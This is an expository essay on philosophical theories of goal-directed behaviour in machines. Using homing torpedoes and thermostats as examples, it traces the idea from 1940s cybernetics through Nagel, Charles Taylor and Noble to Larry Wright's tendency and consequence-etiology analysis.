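# Goals in machines: Larry Wright's account of goal-directed behaviour

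## What it means to say that a machine has a goal

A homing torpedo steers by the sound of a target ship. When the ship changes course, the sound reaches the torpedo from a new direction, the rudder moves, and the torpedo changes course too. Anyone watching is likely to say that it turned in order to hit the ship. People talk in a similar way about guided missiles and thermostats, usually without supposing that these devices want anything. Since the 1940s philosophers have tried to work out whether such sentences can be true of a machine and, if so, what makes them true. In 1972 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that their truth depends on a relation between a piece of behaviour and the results it tends to have.

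An engineer can explain the torpedo's turn without mentioning a goal. Sound arrived from the left, a circuit compared the signals from two microphones, and a motor moved the rudder. It is hard to say what, if anything, "in order to hit the ship" adds to that account. It is also hard to say why hitting the ship should count as the goal when the turn had other results. It also kept the noise dead ahead and ran down the battery a little, and nobody thinks the torpedo turned in order to run down its battery.

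A statement that a torpedo has a goal may not be true. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher of biology Okasha (2022) describes three ways to understand such statements about living things: they might report an objective fact, they might be a human projection that science should discard, or they might be a projection worth keeping because it helps people think. The same three options apply to a torpedo. Okasha also separates the question of what makes a process goal-directed from the question of how anyone can tell that it is. An observer may need to watch a torpedo make several turns before crediting it with a goal, but it does not follow that having a goal consists in making such turns.

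### Why explanation by goals became suspect

A teleological explanation explains something by what it is for or what it aims at, as when we explain the turn by the hit. *Telos* is Greek for "end" or "goal", and in teleology, as Capraru puts it, goals explain means. Such explanations are common in ordinary speech. In *Teleology*, the philosopher Matthew Tugby gives the example that a knife is sharp because its function is to cut. Similarly, we say that bees huddle together to keep warm.

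Tugby thinks it is misleading to teach students, as often happens, that Descartes and his contemporaries threw this sort of explanation out of science along with the rest of Aristotle. Biologists went on asking what organs are for, and in the 1960s their questions about the function of the thymus led to important work in immunology. He suggests that when recent philosophers say science can do without teleology, they usually mean only that anyone with enough patience could in principle restate talk of goals as talk of mechanisms. Still, people were suspicious of teleology, and they had reasons to be.

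One reason is that causes do not come after their effects. The torpedo turns now and the collision comes two minutes later, so the collision cannot be what made the torpedo turn. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, traced the hostility to teleology to people equating it with the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization" (quoted in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*). In *Teleology*, the biologist McShea grants that goal-directedness looks somewhat magical, as if the oak tree were guiding the acorn.

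Tugby regards the charge of backwards causation as a misunderstanding. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. That function explains the knife's sharpness just as well, even though there is no future cutting that could have caused it. A teleological explanation therefore cannot in general be about a future event.

That seems right, but it raises another difficulty, because the goal may never come about. Suppose the torpedo runs out of fuel a hundred metres short. Most people would still say that it had been turning in order to hit the ship, yet there was no hit for them to be talking about. Israel Scheffler raised the problem in 1963 with a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, uses the case to show how little an animal's visible behaviour tells us about its goal. The crouching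 is equally consistent with the cat being after a mouse or a bird. If the cat had caught something, an observer could at least have pointed to the catch.

In people, intentions offer an obvious solution to both difficulties. Someone who drives to the post office to mail a letter intends to mail it. The intention exists before the drive, so it can cause the drive, and it exists even if the post office turns out to be shut. Okasha notes that Nagel himself saw the appeal of tying goals to intentions for the first of these reasons. But a torpedo has no intentions, so this solution raises a third objection, that talk of goals presupposes a mind.

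In 1988 the biologist Ernst Mayr listed four objections to teleological notions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reproduces. The objections are that these notions posit a special life-force, require backwards causation, are for both of these reasons incompatible with mechanistic explanation, and attribute the action of a mind where there is none. Fewer of these objections apply to a torpedo, because nobody thinks it has a life-force or doubts that it is entirely a mechanism. Machines are a simpler test case than organisms in that respect, but a more complicated one in another, because the people behind a torpedo did have a purpose in mind.

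### The terms

The *goal* of a piece of behaviour is the result it is directed at, whether or not it achieves that result. When someone drives to the post office to mail a letter, mailing the letter is the goal of the drive, even if the post office is shut.

A *function* is what a thing or a part is there to do. A knife in a drawer has the function of cutting even though it is doing nothing, so it would be odd to ask about its goal. Okasha says that one can likewise sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Behaviour can have both a function and a goal, and the two often coincide. If the function of a bird's dance is to attract mates, that is presumably its goal as well.

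Wright argued in 1973 that goal and function can differ even in behaviour. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day, and the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, as an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps. Wright thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha points out that escape from predators is the more likely benefit, but agrees that a function may be something that merely accompanies the goal.

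An *artefact* is a thing that someone made. We can tell very little about whether a thing has goals from the fact that it is an artefact. Thermostats and knives are both artefacts, but a thermostat switches the heating on and off as the room cools and warms, whereas a knife does not behave at all.

The *etiology* of something is the causal background that explains why it is there or why it happens. Doctors use the word for the causes of a disease, but a damp patch on a ceiling also has an etiology, perhaps a cracked pipe in the bathroom above. The word does not imply purpose, so describing the patch's etiology does not mean that the pipe leaked in order to stain the ceiling.

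*Plasticity* is the ability to reach the same result from different starting points or by different routes. The person with the letter can get to the post office from home or from work, and along more than one street. Writers on the subject usually pair plasticity with *persistence*, the ability to make up for disturbances along the way. McShea illustrates persistence with the same errand. A phone call interrupts the driver, then a closed road forces a detour, but the driver still arrives. A falcon chasing its prey and a heat-seeking missile both show plasticity and persistence. So does a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from wherever it is released and rolls back after a nudge. But Bedau observes in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the marble and its bowl are not really directed at any goal.

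A *type* is a kind of behaviour, such as mailing letters, and a *token* is one dated instance of it, such as mailing this letter on Tuesday morning. A claim about what a behaviour tends to do is about the type. For example, turning towards the noise may usually end in a hit, even if one particular turn ends in a miss.

### Where a torpedo's goal might lie

Broadly, three kinds of fact could make it true that the torpedo turned in order to hit the ship: facts about the mind of its maker or user, facts about its structure, and facts about how its behaviour is related to the results of that behaviour.

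Perhaps the most natural answer is to look to the machine's maker or user. Engineers designed the torpedo to sink ships, and a crew fired it at this one. On this answer, "it turned in order to hit the ship" is an indirect way of describing what those people were trying to do. This seems to remove all three worries, because the intentions came before the turn, they exist even if the torpedo misses, and they belong to people, who have minds.

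A machine's behaviour, however, can differ from what people intended. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics, pointed out in 1950 that a designer might build a weapon that, contrary to the designer's intentions, is organised in such a way that it kills innocent victims. It would be strange to say that its behaviour was directed at the enemy. Tugby, who cites the case, adds that appealing to the designer's intentions explains one teleological notion by another. This second objection works only against someone trying to explain goals in wholly non-teleological terms, but I think the weapon is a problem even for a philosopher who takes human intentions for granted.

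Users' interest in an outcome does not by itself explain a machine's goals either. Bedau considers the proposal that a system is goal-directed only relative to some human interest in the state it tends towards. This would mean that nothing had goals before people existed, and that undiscovered organisms have none now. Interest also does not seem to be enough. A child may care a great deal whether the marble returns to the bottom of the bowl, but this does not make the marble any more goal-directed.

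If the goal lies in the machine's structure, then whether the machine has a goal depends on how its parts work together now, not on its history or its observers. The feedback theories of the 1940s and 1950s are the main accounts of this kind. Mayr held that a process in an organism is goal-directed when an internal program guides it, and since the program exists before the process begins, nothing in the future has to cause the process. McShea also includes structure outside the machine. In his view, the torpedo's direction comes from the field of sound around the ship, which is large enough to steer the torpedo back from almost anywhere it strays.

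If a machine's goal depends only on its structure, a torpedo assembled by accident could have the same goal as an identical one built in a factory. Some philosophers find this plainly correct and others find it absurd. A defender of the structural answer still has to explain what the torpedo has that the marble in its bowl lacks, and which of several possible outcomes the structure is organised for when none of them occurs.

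Another approach starts from the relation between behaviour and its results. A torpedo's turning regularly results in both hitting ships and running down batteries, but only the hits seem to have anything to do with why torpedoes turn. Wright built his analysis on this thought, adapting an earlier proposal by the philosopher Charles Taylor. On Wright's analysis, behaviour is directed at a goal when it tends to bring that goal about and occurs because it tends to bring it about. For the torpedo, this means that turning towards the noise must tend to produce hits, and that the torpedo must turn towards the noise because turning has that tendency.

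Neither condition mentions a mind or a future event, but the second is unusual because it treats a fact about what causes what as itself a cause. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, takes this literally and builds a formal theory of such causation, using types and tokens of situations, to make sense of what he calls the Taylor-Wright theory. The torpedo shows why some such theory is needed, since its rudder motor responds to a voltage and it is not obvious how a tendency could move the rudder.

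## Goals as a property of feedback machines, 1943 to 1961

The best-known early attempt to find a machine's goal in the machine itself came out of war work. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes how this project led to a short essay that became central to founding cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Wiener and Bigelow wrote the essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow 1943), with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. It argues that some machines are purposeful in their own right. It also proposes reserving the discredited word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which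 the gap between the present state and a set state drives a correction that reduces the gap.

### How the 1943 essay sorted behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues chose to study a thing by recording how what it does to its surroundings depends on what they do to it, rather than by taking it apart. They counted any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings as "behaviour". That definition covers almost everything, so they narrowed it by a series of two-way divisions.

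Behaviour is *active* when the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone behaves passively, and so does a soaring bird, which steers using energy that stays in the air around it. Active behaviour is *purposeful* when it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. The torpedo's goal would be to arrive at the same place and time as the ship.

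"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but keeps the notion of purpose on the grounds that in human action it picks out a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water selects a result, the glass at the mouth, rather than a sequence of muscle contractions. The movements follow without further choice.

They did not think all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel's makers wanted it to move without purpose. A clock has makers with a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not work towards any final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so reaching a target is not intrinsic to how a gun performs, whereas it is intrinsic to how a target-seeking torpedo performs. The clock and the gun each have a purposeful human behind them, but they still did not credit either machine with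 a purpose.

The essay's next division, between teleological and non-teleological purposeful behaviour, made it famous. Engineers speak of feedback whenever some of a device's output returns to it as input. In positive feedback, which can occur in an amplifier, the returning signal has the same sign as the original and adds to it. In negative feedback, the returning signal limits the output. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called purposeful behaviour teleological only if the remaining error controls it while it is going on. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful on their account but not teleological, because the strike is over before a nerve signal from the eye could correct it.

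The essay is not quite consistent here. A few lines before the snake example, it states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Perhaps this means that the snake needs some signal from the frog before it strikes, if not during the strike. It is also doubtful that the essay keeps to its external method, since saying that an error *controls* a movement goes beyond listing inputs and outputs.

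They divided feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes higher-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the stone's path as well as the target's. They considered it a chief merit of the scheme that none of these divisions depends on whether the thing is alive.

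### One correction

Suppose a torpedo is heading straight for a ship, and the ship then moves so that its noise arrives from 10 degrees to the right. The right-hand microphone receives a stronger signal than the left. A circuit converts the difference into a voltage, which drives a motor that moves the rudder to the right. The resulting turn reduces the error in the torpedo's heading, so the two signals become more nearly equal, the voltage falls and the rudder moves back towards the centre.

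If each correction turns the torpedo through half of the remaining error, the error runs 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 degrees and so on towards zero. More generally, let *e* be the error before a correction and let each correction turn the torpedo through *k* times that error. The error that remains is

(1 − *k*) × *e*

When *k* is 0.5, the error halves each time. When *k* is 2.5, the error of 10 degrees to the right becomes 15 degrees to the left, then 22.5 to the right, then almost 34 to the left. The torpedo weaves more and more widely and misses. If the ship's direction stays constant, any value of *k* between 0 and 2 eventually brings the torpedo on to its course, though above 1 it overshoots on the way.

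Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-seeking machine that fails in this way, and compared it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. Such a patient can sit still easily. But when the patient is asked to lift a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. *The Things We Do* points out that the index of Wiener's later book *Cybernetics* includes the word "purpose" only in "purpose tremor", the name of this condition.

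The rudder responds only to events that have already happened. The sound that reaches the microphones left the ship a moment earlier, and the collision, if there is one, plays no part in causing the turn. Nothing in the cycle needs to want or foresee the hit. To that extent, the account deals with the worries about backward causation and about minds, and the mechanism it describes needs only standard engineering parts.

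### Richard Taylor's objections

By 1950 cybernetics had a large following. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor (not Charles Taylor, whose view Wright later adapted) examined the definitions in the essay behind the movement. He argued that if behaviour is any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever other objects move around it, as a milestone would each time a car went past.

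Taylor's complaint about the word "correlation" is more serious. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) used the word to define a goal but never explained it, and in ordinary use two things are correlated if they are mutually related. In that sense, a torpedo that runs out of fuel and sinks is correlated with the seabed, since it ends up in a definite spatial relation to it, so the definition needs some way to exclude the seabed as a goal. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

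According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, the dispute was fundamentally about whether talk of purpose was superfluous, given that ordinary prior causes already explained everything the machines did, as the voltage at the rudder motor explains the torpedo's turn.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some irritation that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to almost everything in their essay, and complained that he had never said what he took purpose to be. Their example of the weapon that kills the wrong people comes from this exchange, and it counts against his suspicion that we read human purposes into machines.

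Taylor accepted that he needed an account of his own and gave one in terms of belief and desire, both taken broadly. A man whose chair collapses under him believed, in this sense, that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. This account makes it easy to say what someone's goal is, but it excludes the torpedo, unless torpedoes have beliefs in some still broader sense, and so gives up what the 1943 paper set out to explain.

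Another problem with the essay is that it defines a goal as a relation to another object and requires feedback signals from that object, which may not exist. Okasha gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a natal stream that has since dried up. The salmon can't stand in a relation to the missing stream or receive signals from it, but it is presumably doing what it would have done if the stream were still there. Okasha thinks such cases undermine any attempt to define goal-directedness by feedback alone. This problem doesn't arise for a thermostat, because its goal is a temperature rather than an object.

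### Braithwaite's plasticity

In 1953 the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite emphasised the variety of routes by which behaviour reaches its end. He used the term field conditions for the circumstances that a system in a given state might meet. Under only some of these conditions does a chain of causes lead from that state to the outcome in question. Braithwaite called the set of favourable conditions the *variancy* of the behaviour, and the behaviour is plastic when the set has more than one member.

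For the guided torpedo, the variancy with respect to a hit includes cases where the ship holds its course, turns to port or slows down, but not cases where it outruns the torpedo. The variancy is much smaller for an unguided torpedo, which hits only if the ship is very nearly where the crew expected it to be.

Gerd Sommerhoff, who worked on a similar theory at about the same time, later gave an example that shows why plasticity seemed so promising. As *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* reports it, a rat that has learned to run a maze will swim to the food if someone floods the maze. The rat ends up in the same place, but hardly any of its muscular movements are the same, so it would be odd to say that it had learned a series of movements.

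### Nagel's state variables and a thermostat

Ernest Nagel gave the most careful version of this approach in 1961. He called a system "directively organized" when its parts are arranged so that it reaches or keeps a certain condition despite disturbances. He did not think that such systems were unique to biology, or that teleological language showed a subject to be special. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, one of his arguments was that physicists can state even classical mechanics in teleological language. They do this with extremal principles, which identify a body's path as the one that, for instance, makes some quantity as small as possible, and nobody infers that the body is trying to minimise that quantity.

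Nagel's definition concerns a system and a condition, G. The *state variables* are the quantities whose values at a given moment together determine whether the system is in G. The system is directively organized with respect to G if, within some range, whenever a change in one variable would by itself take the system out of G, the other variables change in a way that keeps it there or brings it back. Nagel also required the variables to be *independent*, meaning that the value of one at any instant must not determine the values of the others at that instant.

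Take a room with a 2-kilowatt heater and a thermostat set to 20 °C, and let G be the room's being at about 20 °C. Suppose the room loses 0.1 kilowatts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. It settles at the temperature where the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

room temperature = outside temperature + 10 × average heater output

If we count the outside air as part of the system, the state variables are the outside temperature and the heater's average output in kilowatts. When it is 10 °C outside, the heater runs half the time, averaging 1 kilowatt, and the room stays at 20 °C. Then the outside air cools to 5 °C. If the heater still averaged 1 kilowatt, the room would cool to 15 °C. But as the room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a switch that turns on the heater. The heater now runs three quarters of the time, averaging 1.5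 kilowatts, and the room returns to 20 °C.

| Outside temperature | Room if the heater stayed at 1 kW | Heater output with the thermostat | Room with the thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 20 °C | 1 kW | 20 °C |
| 5 °C | 15 °C | 1.5 kW | 20 °C |
| 0 °C | 10 °C | 2 kW | 20 °C |
| −5 °C | 5 °C | 2 kW (its maximum) | 15 °C |

In the last row the heater is already at full power. It also cannot hold the temperature on a hot day, because it cannot cool the room. Both limits are consistent with Nagel's definition, which only requires regulation within a limited range. His favourite example, the human body keeping the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent, has limits too.

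The independence requirement is meant to exclude things that merely settle down, such as the marble in its bowl, whose position alone fixes the force that pulls it back. Outside temperature and heater output meet the requirement. The physics of heat allows the heater to average 1 kilowatt, or none at all, when the air is at 5 °C, and with a jammed switch either could happen. When the two do change together, it is because of how someone has wired the room. The *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* calls the requirement reasonable, and adds that the independence need hold only over the variables' normal range.

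Still, a lot depends on which variables one lists. If we had chosen the temperature of the metal strip and the position of the switch, one would more or less fix the other in a working thermostat, much as the marble's position fixes the force on it. Okasha calls the requirement somewhat obscure, which seems fair. It gives the right answer about thermostats if we already know which quantities to treat as disturbances and which as responses.

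Nagel's definition also does not determine whether the thermostat's goal is the temperature of the room or that of its metal strip. In normal conditions the two temperatures agree, and the system is directively organized with respect to both. But if a lamp keeps the strip 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room, the thermostat will hold the strip at 20 °C and the room at 15 °C. One could reply that the goal was the strip's temperature all along, but then very few thermostats have the goal of heating a room.

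### Goals never reached

If we learn a system's goal by watching it reach the same outcome in many ways, the goal of a system that fails is hard to identify. Tugby quotes the philosopher Lowell Nissen, who calls Braithwaite's kind of account a "trial and success" theory. The 1943 essay had already described a difficult case for such a theory, a machine that overshoots more and more widely. If the machine does this every time, there are no successes from which to infer its goal.

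Scheffler used the example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. Braithwaite could stop requiring the causal chain to reach the goal, but his theory used the successful outcome to identify the goal. Without that outcome, the theory faces what Scheffler called the difficulty of multiple goals. The earlier difficulty about missing objects now takes a form that arises even if there is a mouse in the wall, because the crouching alone does not make the mouse the cat's goal.

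Scheffler anticipated the obvious repair, which is to appeal to what the cat would have done if a mouse had come out. It would have chased the mouse, round the furniture if necessary, and caught it. But Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had been within range, and it was not crouching there for cream. Similarly, a homing torpedo in an empty sea would steer for a ship if one came by, but also for a loudspeaker that made the right noise.

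In other cases the animal has the goal but the "would" statement is false. Tugby imagines that the cat is waiting for a mouse, but that its owner would produce some salmon the moment one appeared. The cat would then abandon the mouse. In a similar case from Nissen, someone means to unlock a door but would give up on seeing how formidable the lock looked. In Douglas Ehring's example, a bird of prey is trying to kill its victims but systematically misjudges its strike and only wounds them. Its actual and hypothetical behaviour both suggest that its goal is to wound.

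In 1976 Andrew Woodfield considered adding a clause on Braithwaite's behalf, to the effect that the outcome would occur *provided nothing got in the way*. Tugby objects that nobody can list all the possible obstacles, and that if an obstacle is just anything that prevents the outcome, the theory means only that the outcome would occur unless it didn't. He compares this with the trouble philosophers have had defining fragility by what would happen to a glass if someone struck it. He does not claim to have shown that no definition could work, but he takes the many failed attempts as a reason to try a different approach.

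Some of these examples are less of a problem for machines than others. A torpedo does not get discouraged, and we can often say in engineering terms what counts as a fault. The bowl of cream example is harder to dismiss, because a machine with simple sensors will respond to many things besides its supposed target.

### Okasha on Nagel and Mayr

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" to distinguish the real goal-directedness of living things from discredited ideas, such as the idea that evolution unfolds according to a plan. Mayr used the word for processes guided by a program, which he took to be a product of evolution. He accepted that feedback often makes such a process more precise, but denied that feedback is what makes it goal-directed.

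Nagel replied that Mayr's account counts too many processes as goal-directed, since the knee reflex is programmed but has no goal. He also objected that we cannot observe the program, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. The *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* accepts this second objection, but Okasha does not, because the objection concerns only how we can tell that a process is goal-directed. The objection is also weaker for artefacts, since we can open a torpedo and inspect its program.

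Okasha thinks Mayr was right to look beyond behaviour for the source of goals, but wrong about what he found there. He thinks that theories like Nagel's have failed to exclude the marble, to single out one goal, or to make sense of goals that are never reached, because they try to infer goals from behaviour. Human behaviour is even harder for such theories to explain, since people switch aims and give up easily, so persistence hardly distinguishes what they do on purpose. But he thinks Mayr's evolved program is at best a metaphor, because genes respond to their surroundings and do not simply supply instructions.

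He would replace it with an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring about the behaviour. If the cases turn out to share no such state, he would conclude that "goal-directed" does not name a natural kind. A tadpole's becoming a frog and a salmon's finding its stream may be alike only in how they seem to us.

The thermostat fits this view fairly well, since the position of its dial stands for 20 °C and the device compares the room's temperature with it. The torpedo fits less clearly. It has a circuit that responds to a difference between two signals, and saying that any part of it represents a ship would stretch the word. Tugby thinks this is the obvious problem with the proposal, since simple goal-directed systems do not seem to have representations in any literal sense.

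### Why the heater runs

Despite this, Thomas Simon still offered a cybernetic account in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976). He observed that most philosophers who had dealt with teleological terms had tried to replace them with non-teleological ones. He cited Braithwaite, Nagel and Sommerhoff as examples for "goal-direction" and "purpose", and named Charles Taylor and Larry Wright as notable exceptions.

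The feedback theorists' aims help explain Wright's dissatisfaction. Rosenblueth and colleagues said that purposefulness, as they defined it, was independent of causality, and that the study of purpose would do well to avoid causal problems. Separating purpose from causality helped make teleology respectable again. It also meant that their definition classified behaviour, whereas people who say that the torpedo turned *in order to* hit the ship usually think they are explaining the turn.

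Suppose we replace the thermostat with a timer that happens to run the heater half the time on Monday, three quarters of the time on Tuesday and all the time on Wednesday. By luck, the outside temperature on those days is 10, 5 and 0 °C, so the room stays at 20 °C. Each fall in the outside temperature would by itself have made the room colder, and each comes with an increase in heating that prevents this, but the outside temperature and the heating are independent of each other. The heater ran longer on Tuesday because of the timer, not in order to keep the room warm, and would have done so even in a heatwave.

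Nagel could exclude the timer by requiring that the extra heating be a response to the cold, which is surely what he had in mind. The thermostat meets this requirement. But calling the heating a response means only that the cold caused it, not that it came on because heating tends to keep the room at 20 °C.

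## From "required for" to "tends to bring about": Wright's analysis, 1964 to 1974

The timer and the thermostat ran the heater for the same hours, so if only the thermostat was working to keep the room warm, the difference must lie in why the heater ran. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor based his account of purpose on why behaviour occurs. He was attacking behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain what animals and people do by laws connecting changes in their surroundings with their movements, without mentioning purposes. Larry Wright later kept the form of Taylor's account but replaced its key term, "required for", with "tends to bring about".

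### What a situation requires

Ayers (1984), in *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, sets out Taylor's definition. In Taylor's sense, we explain a piece of behaviour B teleologically if we explain it by the fact that the state of affairs just before B required B for a goal G to come about. Suppose a mouse has run behind a sofa and the only gap is at the left-hand end. The cat goes left because catching the mouse requires it. Taylor meant the requirement to be enough to produce the behaviour, so if the gap had been at the right-hand end, the cat would have gone right.

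This explanation doesn't appeal to any future event. While the cat is still standing in front of the sofa, it is already true that only a move to the left will lead to the mouse. Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, restates Taylor's idea in terms of what he calls an "instrumental property". An animal has such a property when its position and construction ensure that if it does A soon, it will reach G shortly afterwards, and the cat meets this condition before it moves.

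Taylor insisted that explanations of this kind belong to science. According to Ayers, he called a claim causal if it states that earlier events bring about later ones, empirical if there is some standard way to test it, and mechanistic if it gives causes without mentioning goals. He thought teleological explanations of behaviour are causal and empirical but not mechanistic. Like other good explanations, they make it fairly clear what would have to change for the outcome to change. Whatever explains the behaviour at one level may also have its own explanation at a deeper level.

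Taylor took his dispute with the behaviourists to be about whether the most basic laws of behaviour mention goals. If those laws are teleological, there is an outcome that the animal naturally heads for, and we need a special explanation only when it fails to get there. Newton's law of inertia, by contrast, doesn't single out any place or direction that bodies naturally head for. Taylor thought the question was empirical and that the evidence available in 1964 did not settle it.

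Torpedoes fit this account poorly, because the deepest explanation of a torpedo's turn is about sound, voltages and a motor. Taylor also held that when we explain what people do, "required" has to mean required *in the view of the agent*, and a torpedo presumably has no view of its situation. Taylor found nothing in inanimate nature comparable to the way people and the higher animals sometimes direct what they do.

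### Noble's objection and Taylor's reply

The physiologist Denis Noble learned of Taylor's book from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who encouraged him to write a critique. It appeared in *Analysis* in 1967, and Taylor replied the same year. Noble looked back on the exchange in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022). Taylor's defence of teleology seemed to require that two states could differ in behaviour without differing at a lower level, such as that of the nerves. For example, the cat might go left on Monday and right on Tuesday because catching the mouse required different things on the two days. If there were no matching difference in the cat's nerves, its muscles would have done different things for no reason that a physiologist could ever find. Noble found this difficult to accept.

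Taylor replied that there need not be a gap. Suppose we list a series of behaviour states, B1, B2, B3 and so on, and discover that each occurs together with its own neural state, E1, E2, E3 and so on. Even if the correlation were perfect, only the behaviour states might show a pattern that explains anything. The cat goes left, then right, then over the back of the sofa, each time taking the way to the mouse. This pattern lets us predict what the cat will do when someone moves the sofa. The three neural states might have nothing in common that would help a physiologist predict the fourth.

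Noble found this reply very interesting, but answered that it made the validity of teleological explanations a conceptual issue rather than an empirical one. He still thought so fifty-five years later. If both sides accept all the same correlations, they can't use another correlation to settle which list contains the explanation. This was awkward for Taylor, who had wanted to settle the matter by evidence. Perhaps Noble overstated the point slightly, since physiologists can at least find out whether the neural states show a pattern, even if they can't find out in the laboratory how much of a pattern an explanation needs.

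Noble illustrates the difference between levels with the squid. The zoologist J. Z. Young discovered its giant nerve fibre, which triggers the jet of water that drives the animal away from predators. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley later experimented on this fibre and used the results to build a mathematical model of the nerve impulse. When they won the Nobel Prize for it in 1963, Young is said to have remarked that this was a bit like giving a prize to the typewriter instead of the author. The model describes how an impulse travels along the fibre, but it does not include predators, so nobody could learn from it how such a fast impulse is useful to a squid.

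Taylor's reply helps much less with machines. The engineers who built the torpedo made its voltages follow a simple rule, so the list of its electrical states is at least as orderly as the list of its turns. If a thing has goals only when its lower-level states show no useful pattern, then no torpedo with a clear circuit diagram has goals. Anyone who thinks the torpedo turned in order to hit the ship needs an account on which both the goal and the circuit can explain the turn.

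### Two ways round

In "The Case Against Teleological Reductionism" (1968), Wright complained of an "almost paranoid suspicion of teleological concepts" among empiricist philosophers, who hold that our knowledge of the world rests on observation. He thought they took any use of teleological words as a sign of sloppy thinking. In "Explanation and Teleology" (1972), he tried to show that this suspicion was unfounded. He started from Taylor's formula, criticised it, and offered a modified version.

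Wright's main change to Taylor's definition was to drop the word "required". Suppose the ship is directly behind the torpedo, which can come back towards it equally well by turning to port or to starboard. Neither turn is required for a hit, because the other would do just as well. Taylor's definition therefore implies that whichever way the torpedo turns, it does not turn that way in order to hit the ship, which is surely wrong.

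Taylor could answer that the situation required a turn one way *or* the other. Ayers reports that Taylor allowed for such cases by distinguishing a weaker form of teleological explanation, in which several alternatives would reach the goal, from a stronger form, in which we describe the goal narrowly enough to pick out the route. In Ayers's own example, someone takes the banana from a basket that contains an apple, an orange and a banana. The purpose of getting something to eat explains this only partly. If the person has promised not to eat any more apples or oranges, the purpose of getting a banana explains it better.

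"In order to hit the ship" seems a perfectly good answer to the question of why the torpedo turned to port, even though the goal does not explain why it turned to port *rather than* to starboard. Some slight difference between the microphones might explain that. The problem also extends beyond rare ties, because the more routes there are to a goal, the less often the goal requires any one of them. Taylor's word "required" therefore fits worst where behaviour is most plastic.

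Bennett's restatement avoids "required", but it also needs some care when more than one action would achieve the goal. He asks for a reliable generalisation that whenever doing A would lead the animal to G, and A is within its physical powers, it does A. The proviso about physical powers is sensible, since an animal may be unable to do what would lead it to G. But when the ship is directly astern, turning either to port or to starboard would lead to a hit, and the torpedo can do either. Taken literally, the generalisation implies that it turns both ways at once, so it needs a further clause about choosing between alternatives.

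Wright's own replacement was "tends to bring about". A turn to port tends to bring about a hit even though a turn to starboard does too.

### The two conditions

Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, quotes the analysis in the form that Wright gave it in his book of 1976. S is now the person, animal or machine that behaves:

S does B for the sake of G if and only if

(i) B tends to bring about G, and

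(ii) B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

We can call the first the *tendency condition* and the second the *because condition*. Wright had a parallel formula for functions, which concerns why a thing is there.

The tendency condition is about a type of behaviour, so one failure doesn't violate it. Crouching at mouseholes tends to lead to mice even if the hole in front of Scheffler's cat is empty. The behaviour also doesn't have to succeed most of the time. Suppose 30 of every 100 homing torpedoes hit their target, compared with 5 of every 100 that run straight. Most turns towards the noise end in a miss, but turning makes a hit six times as likely, which seems enough for a tendency. A goal that nothing could bring about is harder to reconcile with the condition, and Lowell Nissen later pressed Wright on this.

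The tendency condition alone is far too weak. The torpedo's turn to port also tends to run down the battery, stir up the water and wear out the rudder bearings. If the condition were sufficient, these and every other regular effect of the turn would be its goals. The difficulty of multiple goals that Scheffler raised against Braithwaite would then be worse than before, since it had involved only things the cat might plausibly want.

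The because condition excludes side effects. Turning drains the torpedo's battery, but the torpedo would turn just as it does now if the battery never ran down. Hitting ships meets the condition, since torpedoes that turn towards noise exist only because doing so leads to hits. Wright called this kind of causal background, in which behaviour occurs because of what it tends to bring about, a *consequence-etiology*.

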